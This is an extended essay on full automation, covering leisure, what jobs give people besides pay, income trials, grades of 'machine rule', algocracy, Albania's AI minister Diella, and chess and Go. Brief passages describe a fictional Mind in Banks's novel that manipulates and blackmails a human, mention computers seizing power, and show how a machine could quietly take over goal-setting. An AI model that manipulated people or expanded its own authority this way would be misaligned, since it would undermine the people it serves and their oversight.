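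According to Time, many scientists in 1965 hoped that computers would let people return to Greek leisure, with machines as the slaves. In *The Statues of Daedalus*, the American socialist Michael Harrington (1965) argued that machine slaves would remove the "fatal immorality" of the Greek arrangement. Everyone could then do what the Athenians considered truly human work, such as politics, research and the arts. Gardening and photography could become serious occupations. He borrowed from Sigmund Freud the idea that work ties people to reality and to one another, and can be deeply satisfying when they choose it freely. Hardly anyone in history had been able to choose their work freely, but machines might make that possible.

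Harrington didn't expect this to happen by itself. He thought that if governments only handed out enough money to keep the machines' products selling, people would end up with the basest and most commercial kinds of leisure. He also feared that the discipline once imposed by hunger might be replaced by "the dictatorship of the programmers", the people who decide what decisions the machines make. The educated few and the consuming mass would be unable to hold a real conversation with each other, so their society could hardly be democratic. Michael had reached much the same conclusion three years earlier.

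One of Harrington's more hopeful arguments was that a society devoted to entertainment would destroy itself, because it would fail to produce the scientists who made its abundance possible. This argument doesn't work under full automation, because machines would be the scientists and the entertainment could go on indefinitely.

### Keynes and the fifteen-hour week

In *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren*, the most famous forecast of mass leisure, the English economist John Maynard Keynes (1930) predicted that within a hundred years, people in progressive countries would live four to eight times as well as they did then. He distinguished absolute needs, which people feel whatever their neighbours have, from relative needs, which people feel only because meeting those needs puts them above their neighbours. Relative needs may have no limit, but he expected people to satisfy their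 absolute needs fairly soon and then turn to other things.

Keynes suggested the fifteen-hour week partly because he thought people had striven for so long that they would need some work to be contented. They should share out whatever work was left, and three hours a day would be enough for most of them. He worried about how they would cope with their free time. He expected something like a general "nervous breakdown", of a kind he thought was already common among well-off wives who had lost their traditional tasks. He saw the idle rich as an early example of life without work, and judged that most of them had "failed disastrously", but he thought people would do better with more experience.

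He was roughly right about income, since output per person in Britain and the United States has grown more than fourfold since 1930. He was much less accurate about hours. The economic historians Michael Huberman and Chris Minns estimate that full-time workers in both countries worked roughly 2,300 hours a year in 1929. By 2017, the average worker worked about 1,700 hours in Britain and 1,750 in the United States, partly because more people worked part-time. A fifteen-hour week, with no holidays, comes to 780 hours a year, so Britain had gone about two-fifths of the way there.

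Economists have offered several explanations:

- **Who gained.** Project Syndicate's *Labor's Paradise Lost* points out that hours stopped falling in the 1980s and that the well-off have taken most of the gains in productivity since then. People whose pay has barely risen can't easily afford to work less. But this doesn't explain why so many surgeons and bankers work long hours.
- **The price of free time.** When someone's hourly pay doubles, she can afford more afternoons off, but each one also costs her twice as much.
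- **Rivalry.** A family that wants a house near the best school has to outbid other families, who are also working longer to afford it.
- **New needs.** Few people in 1930 wanted antibiotics or a flight to Spain, because they couldn't have them.

People have also taken much of their free time as years outside work, which weekly hours don't show. Harrington noticed that American politicians in 1964 were already discussing longer education and earlier retirement as ways to shorten working life. Suppose a woman works 35 hours a week from the age of 22 to 64 and dies at 84. Her average from the age of 18 until her death is about 22 hours a week, which is much closer to Keynes's figure.

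Most of these explanations would no longer apply under full automation. People would lose no pay by taking an afternoon off if nobody would have paid for their work. They would still want to outdo their neighbours, but they couldn't do it by working longer. The people who went on working despite Keynes's forecast had employers who wanted them, so its failure is weak evidence that people would stay busy under full automation. His remedy of sharing out the remaining work would also fail, because there would be none left to share.

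### Who would get the free time

In *The Human Condition*, the German-American political theorist Hannah Arendt (1958) thought automation would free people from labour at a time when society had come to respect little else. By labour she meant the endless effort of staying alive, such as growing and cooking food. She distinguished it from work, which makes lasting things like tables and poems, and from action, which is what people say and do together in public. A few people had always been free from labour, and they had known what to do with their freedom. But in modern society even kings and presidents thought of what they did as a job. She thought nothing could be worse than the likely result, "a society of laborers without labor".

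Karl Marx hoped that people with more free time would turn to higher things. Arendt thought he was assuming that any energy people didn't use in work had to go into something else. In her view, labourers spend their spare time only on consumption, and more free time just makes them greedier. American time-use surveys give her some support. In 2023, people aged 15 and over had a little more than five hours of leisure and sport a day, and spent more than half of it watching television. But Americans also run choirs and coach children's football, so "only" is far too strong. Harrington replied to Freud's claim that the masses were lazy by saying that working people had built a labour movement at great personal risk. They did much of this after work, and it was action in Arendt's sense.

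Arendt wrote as if everyone would be freed from work at the same time. Michael expected free time to be distributed very unevenly during the transition, and he used four leisure classes to describe who would get it.

| Leisure class | Free time | What Michael expected them to do with it |
|---|---|---|
| The unemployed | All day | Watch television, gossip and potter about; perhaps join radical movements |
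| Low-paid workers on short hours | Some | Look for a second job |
| Well-paid workers on short hours | Some | Study, make things by hand, teach and volunteer |
| Overworked professionals and executives | Hardly any more than before | Use any they got as well as the group above |

Michael thought leisure would be a problem mainly for low-paid workers. They would have free time but lack the money and knowledge to do anything new with it, while advertisements showed them glamorous holidays. A father on a four-day week might spend fewer hours at work than his children did at school, and Michael feared this would strain the family. Boredom might lead these workers to take up new activities if they could find cheap ones, or it might make them aggressive.

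His classes also reverse the arrangement in ancient Athens, where the men with leisure governed the city as citizens and the people who worked all day had no say. In Michael's forecast, the most influential people are too busy for leisure, and those with the most leisure have the least influence. So having more free time doesn't show that people have become masters. Full automation would eventually make nearly everyone unemployed, and the difference between Michael's first and third classes would then depend mostly on income and education.

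### What a job provides besides pay

The classic study of people without work comes from Marienthal, an Austrian village where a textile factory, the only large employer, closed at the start of the Depression. The social psychologist Marie Jahoda, with Paul Lazarsfeld and Hans Zeisel, studied its roughly 1,500 inhabitants in the early 1930s. The villagers had more time to read, but library loans fell by about half between 1929 and 1931, even though the library had stopped charging. The researchers timed people walking on the main street and found that men walked slowly and kept stopping, while women, who still had housework to do, moved faster. Many of the men could barely say how they had spent the day.

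The villagers were also poor, so hunger and worry may explain a good deal of this. Jahoda later argued that they had lost something besides money. Apart from pay, she thought a job provides five things that nobody designed it to provide:

- **Time structure:** a reason to be somewhere at a certain hour.
- **Social contact:** regular dealings with people outside the family.
- **Collective purpose:** the sense of being useful to others.
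- **Status:** respect from other people.
- **Activity:** goals set by someone else, which get people moving.

She accepted that hobbies and volunteering could supply some of each, but thought only employment supplied enough of all five.

Paul, Scholl and colleagues (2023), in *Employment status, psychological needs, and mental health*, combined the results of many studies to test this. People with jobs reported more of all five than unemployed people did. Retired people lacked them almost as badly as the unemployed, though they weren't short of money. Students were much closer to people with jobs. The results for homemakers pointed the same way but were not statistically significant. Together with money, the five accounted for 19% of the variation in mental health, which is substantial but leaves most of it unexplained. This is a correlation, and depressed people may find it harder to keep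 a job or to see the purpose of what they do.

Some jobs supply very little of what Jahoda's theory says employment provides, such as time structure and social contact. Beck, Warren and Lyonette (2024), in *Is any job better than no job?*, point out that on-call work with shifts that change from week to week gives a worker no settled rhythm. They also note that critics accuse the theory of glorifying paid employment. But *The need for work*, a survey of 998 Germans, found that even unskilled manual workers had more time structure, social contact, collective purpose and activity than people without jobs.

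Students' lives suggest that most items on the list require an organised activity, but not necessarily a job. Nobody pays students, but they have a timetable, classmates and essays to hand in. It probably matters that they face consequences for not turning up. A walking club may also meet at a fixed time, but its members can stay at home when it rains. People without jobs might therefore do better with commitments that are awkward to break, such as a part in a play.

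Status depends less on having a job than on having an acceptable reason not to have one. The German survey found no significant difference in status between people with jobs and students, homemakers and retired people. In "Changing Identity" (2014), which also used German data, the economists Clemens Hetschko, Andreas Knabe and Ronnie Schöb found that unemployed people became considerably more satisfied with their lives when they reached retirement, although they had no job before or after. Their explanation is that nobody expects a pensioner to work. If they are right, part of the misery of unemployment comes from living among people who think one ought to have a job, and that part might fade if hardly anyone had one.

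Collective purpose is the hardest to replace. Volunteer firefighters feel useful because houses would burn down without them. If machines put out fires faster, the volunteers could keep their rota, friendships and uniforms, but they would know the village didn't need them.

### People who get money without working

Lottery winners provide some of the best evidence of what people do when they need to work less, because chance decides who wins. In "The Effect of Wealth on Individual and Household Labor Supply" (2017), David Cesarini and colleagues compared Swedish players who had the same chance of winning but won different amounts. Winners earned less afterwards, by about 1.1% of the prize each year, or about $1,500 a year for a $140,000 prize. The effect appeared at once, lasted for years, and was similar for men and women and for people of different ages.

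By this estimate, the bookkeeper who earned $50,000 a year would still earn about $39,000 a year if she won the $1 million that could replace her salary. The estimate is based mostly on much smaller prizes, so applying it to $1 million is a stretch, but it suggests that many people with enough money to live on would keep working.

They also seem to be happy with the money. Erik Lindqvist, Robert Östling and Cesarini later surveyed Swedish players 5 to 22 years after they won. Those with large prizes were more satisfied with their lives, and the effect showed no sign of wearing off. The effects on day-to-day happiness and mental health were smaller.

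Poorer people who receive a regular income also work a little less. OpenResearch, a nonprofit that Sam Altman helped to fund, ran a trial in Texas and Illinois from 2020 to 2023. It chose 1,000 people at random from a group on low incomes and gave them $1,000 a month for three years, with no conditions. Another 2,000 people received $50 a month for comparison. Eva Vivalt and colleagues reported in 2024 that people with the larger payment were 2 percentage points less likely to be in the labour market. They worked 1.3 to 1.4 hours a week less, or about nine working days a year. Excluding the payments, their income was about $1,500 a year lower.

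Participants spent most of the time they gained on leisure. The researchers found no improvement in job quality and no clear increase in education, although younger participants may have studied more. Stress fell and mental health improved in the first year, but these benefits had gone by the second. This gives some support to Arendt's view of spare time, although participants gained only an hour and a half a week, which is hardly enough to change how someone lives.

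Alaska's dividend is permanent, and everyone gets it. Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu compared Alaska with a weighted combination of other states that resembled it before the payments began. They found no effect on the share of people with jobs, but the share working part-time rose by 1.8 percentage points. They suggest that some people worked less, but that Alaskans spent their dividends in local shops and restaurants, which then needed more staff. Under full automation, machines would do that extra work.

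Retirement is a better guide to life without any job, but its effect on health is hard to measure because illness makes some people retire. Maria Fitzpatrick and Timothy Moore avoided this problem in "The Mortality Effects of Retirement" (2018) by looking at deaths around the age of 62, when Americans can first claim a Social Security pension. Deaths among men rose by about 2% immediately after they turned 62. The rise for women was smaller and might have been due to chance. In 2015, Daniel Hallberg and colleagues found the opposite effect in Sweden. Army employees aged 55 and over who were offered early retirement later spent less time in hospital and were less likely to die. The effect of leaving a job on health therefore varies, and may depend on whether the person wanted to leave, what the job was like and what they do next.

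None of this shows what life would be like in a society that needed nobody's work. A lottery winner can still take a job, and most do. If she gives it up, other people still work, including those who teach her children and run her tennis club. Participants in the OpenResearch trial knew that the money would stop after three years. Pensioners have forty years of useful work to look back on and neighbours who think they have earned their rest, but a child born under full automation would never have either.

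Marienthal comes closer in one way, because nearly a whole community lost its work together, but it lost its income too. The Swedish winners had the income, but they lived among millions of people with jobs. No study has examined a whole population that was secure and comfortable and had never expected to work. The idle rich who worried Keynes are perhaps the closest example, but they had servants and social standing that the dependants of P4 would lack.

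### Games and purpose in a solved world

Philosophers disagree about whether people who had money, company and plenty to do could live well if nothing they did was useful. The Irish philosopher John Danaher argues in *Automation and Utopia* (2019) that they could. He thinks paid work makes most people's lives worse, and he would welcome its end. But he worries that machines would also take over science, medicine and the solving of moral and social problems, so that people's efforts would make little difference to the world.

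People could try to keep up with machines by merging with them, but Danaher prefers what he calls a virtual utopia. He uses "virtual" to include activities that take place without a computer simulation. A village tennis final counts, because the players care a great deal about winning even though little outside the court depends on it.

Danaher relies on the philosopher Bernard Suits, who wrote in *The Grasshopper* (1978) that playing a game is "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles". A golfer could drop the ball into the hole by hand, but she hits it with a club from 300 yards away because otherwise she wouldn't be playing golf. A machine that is better at getting balls into holes is no use to her. This is why people still play chess against one another decades after computers overtook them. In games, people can become skilful, show courage and make friends. Danaher insists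 that they really do these things, unlike someone in Robert Nozick's imaginary "experience machine", which only makes its users feel as if they did.

Nick Bostrom considers a harder case in *Deep Utopia* (2024), a "solved world" where technology is about as good as it can get and people govern themselves well. Machines would then make people unnecessary even in their hobbies, because many hobbies are partly a means to something else. Someone who runs to stay fit has less reason to run if a pill works just as well. Someone who enjoys looking for clothes has less reason to look if a machine can pick ones she will like better. More disturbingly, Bostrom applies the same reasoning to bringing up children.

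He thinks life would still have value in pleasure and in rich experiences, such as being moved by a landscape. People could do things for their own sake, or give themselves artificial purposes, as golfers do. Some purposes would also remain because other people care who does a thing. If a grandmother wants her granddaughter to say the family prayer at her funeral, a machine with a nicer voice can't take the granddaughter's place. Purposes of this kind seem the most promising, because they partly restore Jahoda's collective purpose. People could need one another even if nobody needed their labour. But these purposes depend on people continuing to want such things from each other, and they might not if machines proved to be better company.

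The main objection to all this is that an achievement is worth less when a machine could have done better. Gwen Bradford's *Achievement* (2015) suggests a reply. She argues that an achievement is something difficult that a person brings about competently, and that much of its value comes from the difficulty. Climbing a mountain is still difficult when a helicopter could have flown the climber to the summit, so the climb keeps that part of its value.

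The reply is much weaker when the result matters. Suppose a chemist spends twenty years developing a drug that a machine could have designed in an afternoon. Her work is as difficult as ever, but patients die in the meantime because she refused to use the machine. If the machine has already designed the drug, she can only solve the problem as an exercise. In "Games and the Good" (2006), the philosopher Thomas Hurka argued that success in games is valuable, but less so than equally difficult success at something that is good in itself. If he is right, full automation would leave people with only the less valuable kind of achievement.

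This loss would extend beyond the few people who develop drugs. A plumber feels a modest version of the chemist's satisfaction when she gets a family's heating working in January. She could still fit pipes for fun, and might become very good at it, but she would no longer have the satisfaction of helping the family, because they would have called a machine that could fix the heating sooner.

Aristotle considered a similar objection to teaching boys music, that they could just listen to professionals, who would always play better. He answered that people who have never performed find it hard to judge a performance. This is a good reason to keep doing some things that machines do better. Someone who has written contracts, if only as an exercise, is more likely to notice when a machine has left out a clause, though this matters only if somebody will act on what she notices.

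Of the ways Athenians used their leisure, politics is the one machines would be least able to take over by doing it better. A machine might choose wiser laws than an assembly would, but people who let it choose for them are no longer governing themselves. Governing could therefore give citizens who still had power a serious purpose, even if machines were better at it. It couldn't do the same for the dependants of P4, however much free time they had, because they would have nothing to decide.

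## What a culture under machine rule would look like

*Machine rule* is an order in which machines make the decisions that bind people. Life under it would depend a good deal on how far it went, since people could hand over their decisions partly or completely. They would give up less control by asking a machine how to vote than by having it set their taxes, and they would give up the most by having it decide what taxes are for.

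### Three grades of machine rule

At the lowest grade of machine rule, machines advise and people comply. A magistrate is free to reject the sentence a machine recommends, but hardly ever does. At the middle grade, machines carry out goals that people set. Voters ask for shorter hospital queues, and a machine reassigns nurses and money without needing anyone's approval. At the highest grade, machines set the goals too. They might decide that a city needs fewer hospitals and more forest, and residents would learn of the decision only as it was being carried out.

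If a magistrate follows a machine's advice in 99 cases out of 100, her record won't show which of them is deciding. She may have studied every case and agreed, or she may have stopped reading the files. The court could find out by slipping in some bad recommendations and counting how many she rejects. She will probably come to agree with the machine more often if she has to write three pages to reject its advice and nothing to accept it.

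The boundary between the middle and highest grades is blurred, because people usually state their goals vaguely. Suppose a council asks a machine for safer streets. Banning cars from the centre would save L lives a year and cost residents C in lost time and trade. The machine should recommend the ban if

v × L > C

where v is the amount the council would pay to save one life. If the ban would save ten lives and cost $40 million, the machine should recommend it when v is $5 million but not when v is $3 million. A council that never chose v has left part of the goal to the machine or to whoever trained it. Most of what people want from a government involves trade-offs like this one, so a machine could acquire a lot of influence over goals while everyone believed it was only carrying them out.

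### Algocracy and opaque decisions

Philosophers have mostly discussed the two lower grades. Danaher's *The Threat of Algocracy* uses "algocracy" for a system of government in which algorithms organise the information behind public decisions, and so limit how people can take part in those decisions. The sociologist A. Aneesh had already used the word to distinguish systems in which programs steer people from markets, where prices do, and bureaucracies, where rules do. Danaher explicitly leaves out computers that seize power and use it for their own ends, which would be one way to reach the highest grade.

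He sorts systems by how much people can intervene, using terms from the debate about military drones. With a human *in* the loop, a tax office's algorithm picks people to audit only when an official asks it to. With a human *on* the loop, it searches the records constantly and issues recommendations or even court summonses by itself, and officials choose whether to act on them. With humans *out* of the loop, nobody reviews what it does. These categories don't cover who chose the system's aim, so a tax system with nobody in the loop may still be doing exactly what parliament asked for.

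Danaher separates two complaints about such systems. One is that they are hidden, because they collect and use people's data without consent. The other is that they are opaque, because people can't understand the reasons for a decision even when they can see everything that went into it. A privacy law can deal with hidden data collection but not with opacity. If the algorithm relies on thousands of factors that nobody can put into words, an official overseeing it is poorly equipped to challenge it, much like Bainbridge's operator.

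Danaher thinks opacity matters because public decisions are coercive. A tax office can take someone's money whether or not she agrees, so its procedure needs *legitimacy*, the property that gives it a right to do this. Some philosophers think legitimacy comes only from good results, and others only from a good procedure, such as one that affected people can follow and contribute to. Danaher thinks it takes both. If only results mattered, a court could legitimately mistreat witnesses whenever this made its verdicts more accurate. A purely procedural standard would let the court hear everyone respectfully and then reach a plainly disastrous decision.

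Danaher's argument adapts a warning from the philosopher David Estlund. If political questions have better and worse answers, and some people are better at finding the better ones, it seems to follow that decisions would be more legitimate if those people made them all. Estlund calls this system epistocracy. Danaher applies the same reasoning to algorithms. As algorithms improve, their results strengthen the case for letting them decide, but people may be able to follow less and less of what they do. He doubts that there is a good solution. Resisting the algorithms would mean giving up better decisions, and he expects attempts to accommodate them, such as enhancing human abilities, to fall short.

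*The root of algocratic illegitimacy* (2025), a reply in the same journal, argues that opacity isn't wrong in itself and makes government illegitimate only when it leads to violations of duties owed to the public. For example, a minister who won't explain why she closed a school breaks such a duty. Algorithms don't seem to have duties of this kind, so the paper concludes that critics of algocracy need another basis for their complaint.

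The duty to give reasons may stay with whoever put the algorithm to work. A court that sentences people by a formula nobody can follow, for example, still owes the prisoner its reasons. This argument covers the two lower grades fairly well, but it is less useful for the highest, where there may be no person left who chose the aim and could be asked to defend it. Pettit's objection to kindly masters would still apply there if such machines count as agents.

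### Albania's AI minister

In September 2025, Edi Rama, the prime minister of Albania, announced that an AI system called Diella would join his cabinet. It would manage and award all public contracts and make the process "100% free of corruption", according to MercoPress' *Albania appoints AI minister to handle tenders* (2025). This would have been machine rule of the middle grade, since people had chosen the goal and the machine would make binding decisions about who got the money. Ta Nea's *Δικαστικές περιπέτειες για την πρώτη AI υπουργό* (2026) quotes Rama's argument that technology has no friends, accepts no coffees and fears no reprisals. He called Albania a country of cousins, where fair dealing is hard.

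Diella started as a chatbot that helped people use a government website. Shehu (2026), in *World's first virtual minister in court in Albania*, reports that the actor Anila Bisha had licensed her face and voice for the chatbot. She was watching the presentation of the new cabinet with her family when she saw her likeness introduced as a minister. Strangers began to call her "Minister Diella" in the street. She is suing for €1 million, and a court in Tirana has refused to suspend the avatar but allowed her case to continue.

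In a recorded video shown in parliament, the avatar promised decisions without favouritism. A year later, it was still unclear what Diella did. According to ABC Color's *Diella, la "ministra" de IA contra la corrupción, envuelta en un escándalo* (2026), journalists from the Balkan Investigative Reporting Network could not establish its role in public tenders, and the head of the procurement agency told them that officials had only just finished drafting the technical specifications. Rama's claims had become more modest. IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026) reports him as saying that Diella would eventually help to monitor purchases and evaluate tenders. Albeu's *After “Diella,” “Gjoni” is created* reports that when he announced a second system, Gjoni, he said that, contrary to the original plan, anyone with doubts would be able to check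 the process by hand.

Prosecutors accused officials at the state agency that built and runs Diella of rigging tenders worth tens of millions of euros in return for bribes. ABC Color reports no sign that anyone used Diella to do this. But the case shows the weak point in Rama's argument, which is that the people who maintain a machine, choose its data and read its output can take bribes even if the machine can't.

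Thirty-nine opposition members of parliament asked Albania's Constitutional Court to annul the decrees behind Diella's appointment. The court rejected their request on 8 October 2026, as Albanian Daily News' *Albania’s Constitutional Court Rejects Opposition Bid to Overturn ‘Diella’ Appointment* (2026) reports. Radio Nacional's *Rrëzimi i kërkesës për shfuqizimin e "Diellës", Kushtetuesja zbardh vendimin* (2026) explains that the court regards Diella as an instrument for processing data, with no legal personality and no capacity to act independently. The court found that the constitutional rules for choosing ministers don't apply, because the decrees never made Diella a minister in the legal sense. It also found that AI can't acquire or transfer public powers, that institutions must be able to suspend it, and that responsibility always stays with the official to whom the law gave the power.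 Two judges would have struck the decrees down, according to *Kushtetuesja rrëzon kërkesën për shfuqizimin e dekreteve për ministren virtuale* (2026).

The ruling gives legal form to the answer that duties stay with people. The president's decree had made Rama responsible for Diella, as Tirana Times (2025) reported, but nobody had named a person who would answer in law for particular decisions. If Diella ever does evaluate tenders, a losing bidder will need to know whom to sue, and the official responsible will need to understand the evaluation well enough to defend it. For now, Diella doesn't clearly reach even the lowest grade of machine rule, because there is little public evidence that it has given officials any advice to follow.

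### Whether people want machines to govern

Support for replacing politicians with machines depends heavily on how pollsters ask about it. In its 2019 *European Tech Insights* survey, the Center for the Governance of Change at IE University in Spain asked people in eight European countries whether they favoured letting an AI make important decisions about running their country, and about 25% were somewhat or totally in favour. In the 2021 survey, it asked about reducing the number of national parliamentarians and giving those seats to an AI with access to people's data. 51% of Europeans were in favour, including 66% in Spain and 59% in Italy, while 69% in Britain were against. 75% of Chinese respondents supported the idea, and 60% of Americans opposed it.

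These figures don't show that support doubled in two years, because the set of countries changed and the second question combines two proposals. Getting rid of politicians is popular even without replacing them with machines. In September 2020, about 70% of Italian voters approved cutting their parliament from 945 members to 600. The 2021 survey also had only 2,769 respondents in eleven countries, or about 250 in each, so the national figures could easily be off by six points in either direction.

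In an experiment reported in *Artificial intelligence for political decision-making in the European Union*, Christopher Starke and Marco Lünich (2020) had 572 people judge decisions made by politicians alone, by an AI system alone or by both together. The participants considered the existing arrangement, in which politicians decide alone, the most open to citizens. But they rated the process and its results about as highly when politicians worked with AI. They tended to see AI as illegitimate when it decided alone.

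Many people seem willing to accept advice from machines but are divided about going beyond that. However, they were judging systems they had never lived under. None of these questions distinguishes between a machine that carries out voters' aims and one that chooses the aims. Someone tired of corrupt ministers might welcome the first and be horrified by the second.

### Hilton's "cyberculture" and Michael's "logic"

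The first people to name such a culture were more interested in how people would live than in who would govern. Alice Mary Hilton, a British-American writer on computing, coined "cyberculture" in 1963 for the way of life that becomes possible when machines under a single computer carry out an entire production process. The word now usually refers to life on the internet. Hilton described ploughs that pulled themselves and fried chickens that flew onto people's plates.

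Hilton hoped that people freed from such work would turn to "human tasks", and in 1964 she founded an institute to study the change. She also argued that the age of cyberculture would need its own ethos, because people wouldn't learn how to live with abundance just by having it. By the late 1960s, the Vietnam War and social unrest had made her much more pessimistic. Under her definition, machines run production and people decide its purpose, which is the middle grade applied to an economy.

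Michael made a similar point in the last paragraph of his pamphlet. He wrote that a cybernated world would need its own "logic", distinct from that of computers, if its inhabitants were to find it coherent. He thought that Americans in 1962 solved their problems mainly by non-mathematical standards, and that their society made sense to most of them, although some found it more or less pointless. The cybernated generations would also need such standards, but he admitted that nobody knew what they would be.

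A culture has to make sense of inequality, among other things. Many people accept that a surgeon has a bigger house than a porter because she trained for years and works hard. That explanation may be unfair to the porter, but both of them know it and can argue about it. If neither had a job, people would need another explanation for why one family lives by the sea and another beside the motorway. It could be inheritance, a lottery or a machine's assessment of merit, but people would have to find it believable.

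Michael expected the change to come too fast for new attitudes to take hold. They would need "culture-bearers", meaning parents and teachers, and there was little time to prepare enough of them. Parents would be raising children for a way of life they hadn't lived themselves. He feared that if the new standards proved inadequate, frustration might lead to a "war of desperation", ostensibly against a foreign enemy but really aimed at destroying most of society's advanced technology. This is his least supported forecast, because he didn't explain how bored people would start such a war. His more modest claim, that people can have enough to live on and still find their society senseless, is much easier to believe given the findings from Marienthal.

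### Four imagined societies

Novelists have described the standards of a culture under machine rule in far more detail than forecasters have. Their stories are thought experiments, not evidence about what would happen, because the author decides whether the machines fail. The stories can still help readers distinguish things that people tend to confuse, such as being comfortable and being free to leave.

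Samuel Butler sketched a society ruled by machines in "Darwin among the Machines", an 1863 letter to a New Zealand newspaper. E. M. Forster's story "The Machine Stops" appeared in 1909. The Swedish physicist Hannes Alfvén published *The Tale of the Big Computer* in 1966 under the name Olof Johannesson. From 1987, the Scottish novelist Iain M. Banks wrote a series of novels about a galactic society called the Culture.

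| | Who decides | What people do | What earns status | Whether people can leave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Butler | The machines | Feed and repair the machines | Being useful, like a good horse | Hardly, because they can't live without machines |
| Forster | A committee in name, the Machine in practice | Sit in underground rooms and exchange ideas | Having ideas, preferably second-hand ones | Only to the surface, where they expect to die |
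| Alfvén | Computers, which have replaced politicians | Less and less that matters | Being useful to the computers, while it lasts | No, because they depend on the computers |
| Banks | Vastly intelligent machines called Minds, with some referendums | Whatever they like | Reputation and skill | Yes |

Butler wrote that people would become to machines what horses and dogs are to people, and would probably be better off tame than wild. He expected machines to treat people well because they would need people to look after them and help them reproduce. Under full automation, machines could do both themselves, so that reason disappears. Butler himself wasn't really optimistic, since he ended the letter by calling for war to the death against every machine.

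Forster shows how people could slide from one grade to another without being ordered to. His characters have built a system that supplies air, food, music and conversation, and no living person understands all of it. When the music develops a fault, they complain, wait and get used to it. They start to worship the Machine while still insisting that people made it. Then it breaks down and kills them. That ending makes the case against the Machine too easy, because anyone would object to a system that collapses. A Machine that never failed would raise the harder question of what, if anything, its contented inhabitants were missing.

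In Alfvén's book, a narrator who may be a computer tells the history of the world and treats human beings mainly as the species that prepared the way for computers. In this account, people found government too complicated for the human brain, so handing it to computers was progress. The humour comes from the narrator never sounding hostile. Children taught this history at school might grow up seeing human achievements as a rather slow introduction to the age of computers, even if the machines treated them very well.

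Banks's Culture is the only one of the four where many readers would want to live. It has no money and hardly any laws, and whole groups have left it over disagreements about war. But the Minds understand people so well that it is hard to know how free people's choices are. In *The Player of Games* (1988), a machine helps a famous board-game player cheat in a match, then blackmails him into accepting a dangerous mission abroad. The reader learns at the end that the blackmailer was working for the Culture's secret service, and that the machines had arranged for him to accept a mission he was always free to refuse.

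The last of the four columns probably matters most for judging whether people in such a society are dependants. In Emerson's terms, people who can leave have an alternative, which gives them some power even over a machine. But a right to leave does little for someone who has no land or tools and doesn't know how to grow food.

### Chess and Go

Chess and Go players have lived with superior machines for years. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. In 2016, DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best Go players in the world, by four games to one. The gap has since become enormous. Chess ratings predict a player's average score per game, counting a draw as half a point, as

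E = 1 / (1 + 10^(d/400))

where d is the opponent's rating minus the player's own. The best people have ratings of around 2,850 and the best chess programs around 3,600, which gives an expected score of about 0.013, or one point in 76 games. This is only a rough guide, because programs get their ratings mostly by playing one another.

Chess is more popular than ever. Chess.com reached 100 million registered members in December 2022 and passed 200 million in 2025. Many of those accounts are inactive, and the pandemic and the television series *The Queen's Gambit* explain part of the boom, but hardly anyone seems to have given up chess because machines play it better. Go has had no comparable boom, but the number of players in Japan had been falling for decades before AlphaGo. Lee Sedol, who lost to AlphaGo in 2016, did give up. When he retired in 2019, he said that even if he became the best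 player, there was an entity that could not be defeated. He had more to lose than an amateur because he had devoted his life to being the best.

Chess spectators prefer to watch people. Programs play each other online at a far higher standard than any world championship match, but few people watch. Broadcasts of human games use a program to evaluate the position, and a bar on the screen shows beginners who is winning. Much of the suspense comes from knowing the best move and waiting to see whether the grandmaster will find it.

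People have become better players too. In *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (2023), Minkyu Shin and colleagues used a Go program to judge 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021. The moves became markedly better after superhuman programs appeared. Players also tried more moves that nobody had played before, and those moves were better than earlier novelties. Sukwoong Choi and colleagues found that the improvement was greatest in the opening and among younger players. Memorising a machine's choices helps most in the opening, so some of the gain may come from recall rather than understanding.

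The machine can also help people who lack good teachers. *Training with AI* (2023), by Fabian Gaessler and Henning Piezunka, found that the chess computers that spread from the late 1970s helped players partly by standing in for scarce human training partners. But some coaches keep the machine away from children at first. Gukesh Dommaraju, who became world chess champion in 2024 at 18, trained without programs until he was close to grandmaster strength, because his coach wanted him to learn to think for himself.

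Chess culture needs policing against cheating. In 2019, the Latvian-Czech grandmaster Igors Rausis, who was 58 and rising fast in the rankings, consulted a phone in a toilet cubicle during a tournament in Strasbourg. He admitted it, and the international federation took away his title. Organisers now use metal detectors and delayed broadcasts, while websites compare players' moves with a machine's. A brilliant game can therefore make people suspicious, which is a loss in a culture that admires brilliance.

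Correspondence chess, in which players have days for each move, shows what happens without a ban. Its international federation allows computer help, and at the top level nearly all games now end in draws. For a time, people and programs played better together than either did alone. In a 2005 online tournament that allowed any combination, two American amateurs with three ordinary computers finished ahead of grandmasters who also had computers. Programs have since improved so much that a person adds very little, and overruling the program usually produces a worse move.

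Chess is good evidence that people can go on admiring one another, competing and improving alongside better machines. They also readily accept the machine's judgement. Commentators routinely call a move a mistake because the program rates it as one, sometimes before they can explain why. Chess training is thus a small example of the lowest grade of machine rule.

Much else about chess wouldn't carry over to a whole society. Banning machines from chess games harms no one, because nobody's food depends on how well the game is played. A hospital that banned a machine that operated better than its surgeons would kill patients. Professional players live on money from fans, sponsors and pupils, who mostly earn it outside chess. Players who tire of machines can also quit the game, but citizens can't opt out of institutions such as the tax system.

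The rules of chess also fix the goal. However strong a program becomes, it can't replace checkmate with a different aim, so people can follow its advice without letting it change what they are trying to do. In politics and in private life, people still argue about what their goals should be, and a machine that advises them may influence that argument too.

### How machines could shape culture itself

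In *Machine Culture*, Levin Brinkmann and colleagues (2023) describe how machines could influence culture. They treat culture as something that evolves as people come up with new ideas and practices, pass some of them on, and keep some while dropping others. Machines can now take part in all three processes. They produce stories, pictures and strategies, they teach and answer questions, and recommendation algorithms help determine which videos or posts people see.

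Go players have already adopted ideas from machines. Professionals had long considered it poor play to invade a corner early at the 3-3 point. AlphaGo and its successors did it often, players studied their games, and the move became common. The players had a good test of the new idea, since those who used it well won more games. A new way of mourning or a new political slogan has no such test, so it could spread because it is good, because it is catchy or because a machine happened to suggest it to everyone.

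When many people take suggestions from the same machine, their work tends to become more alike. In *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity of novel content* (2024), Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser had about 300 people write very short stories and let some of them get ideas from GPT-4. Readers found the assisted stories more creative on average, especially when the writer was less creative to begin with. But the assisted stories resembled one another more. Each writer had a reason to accept the help, even though it left readers with less variety.

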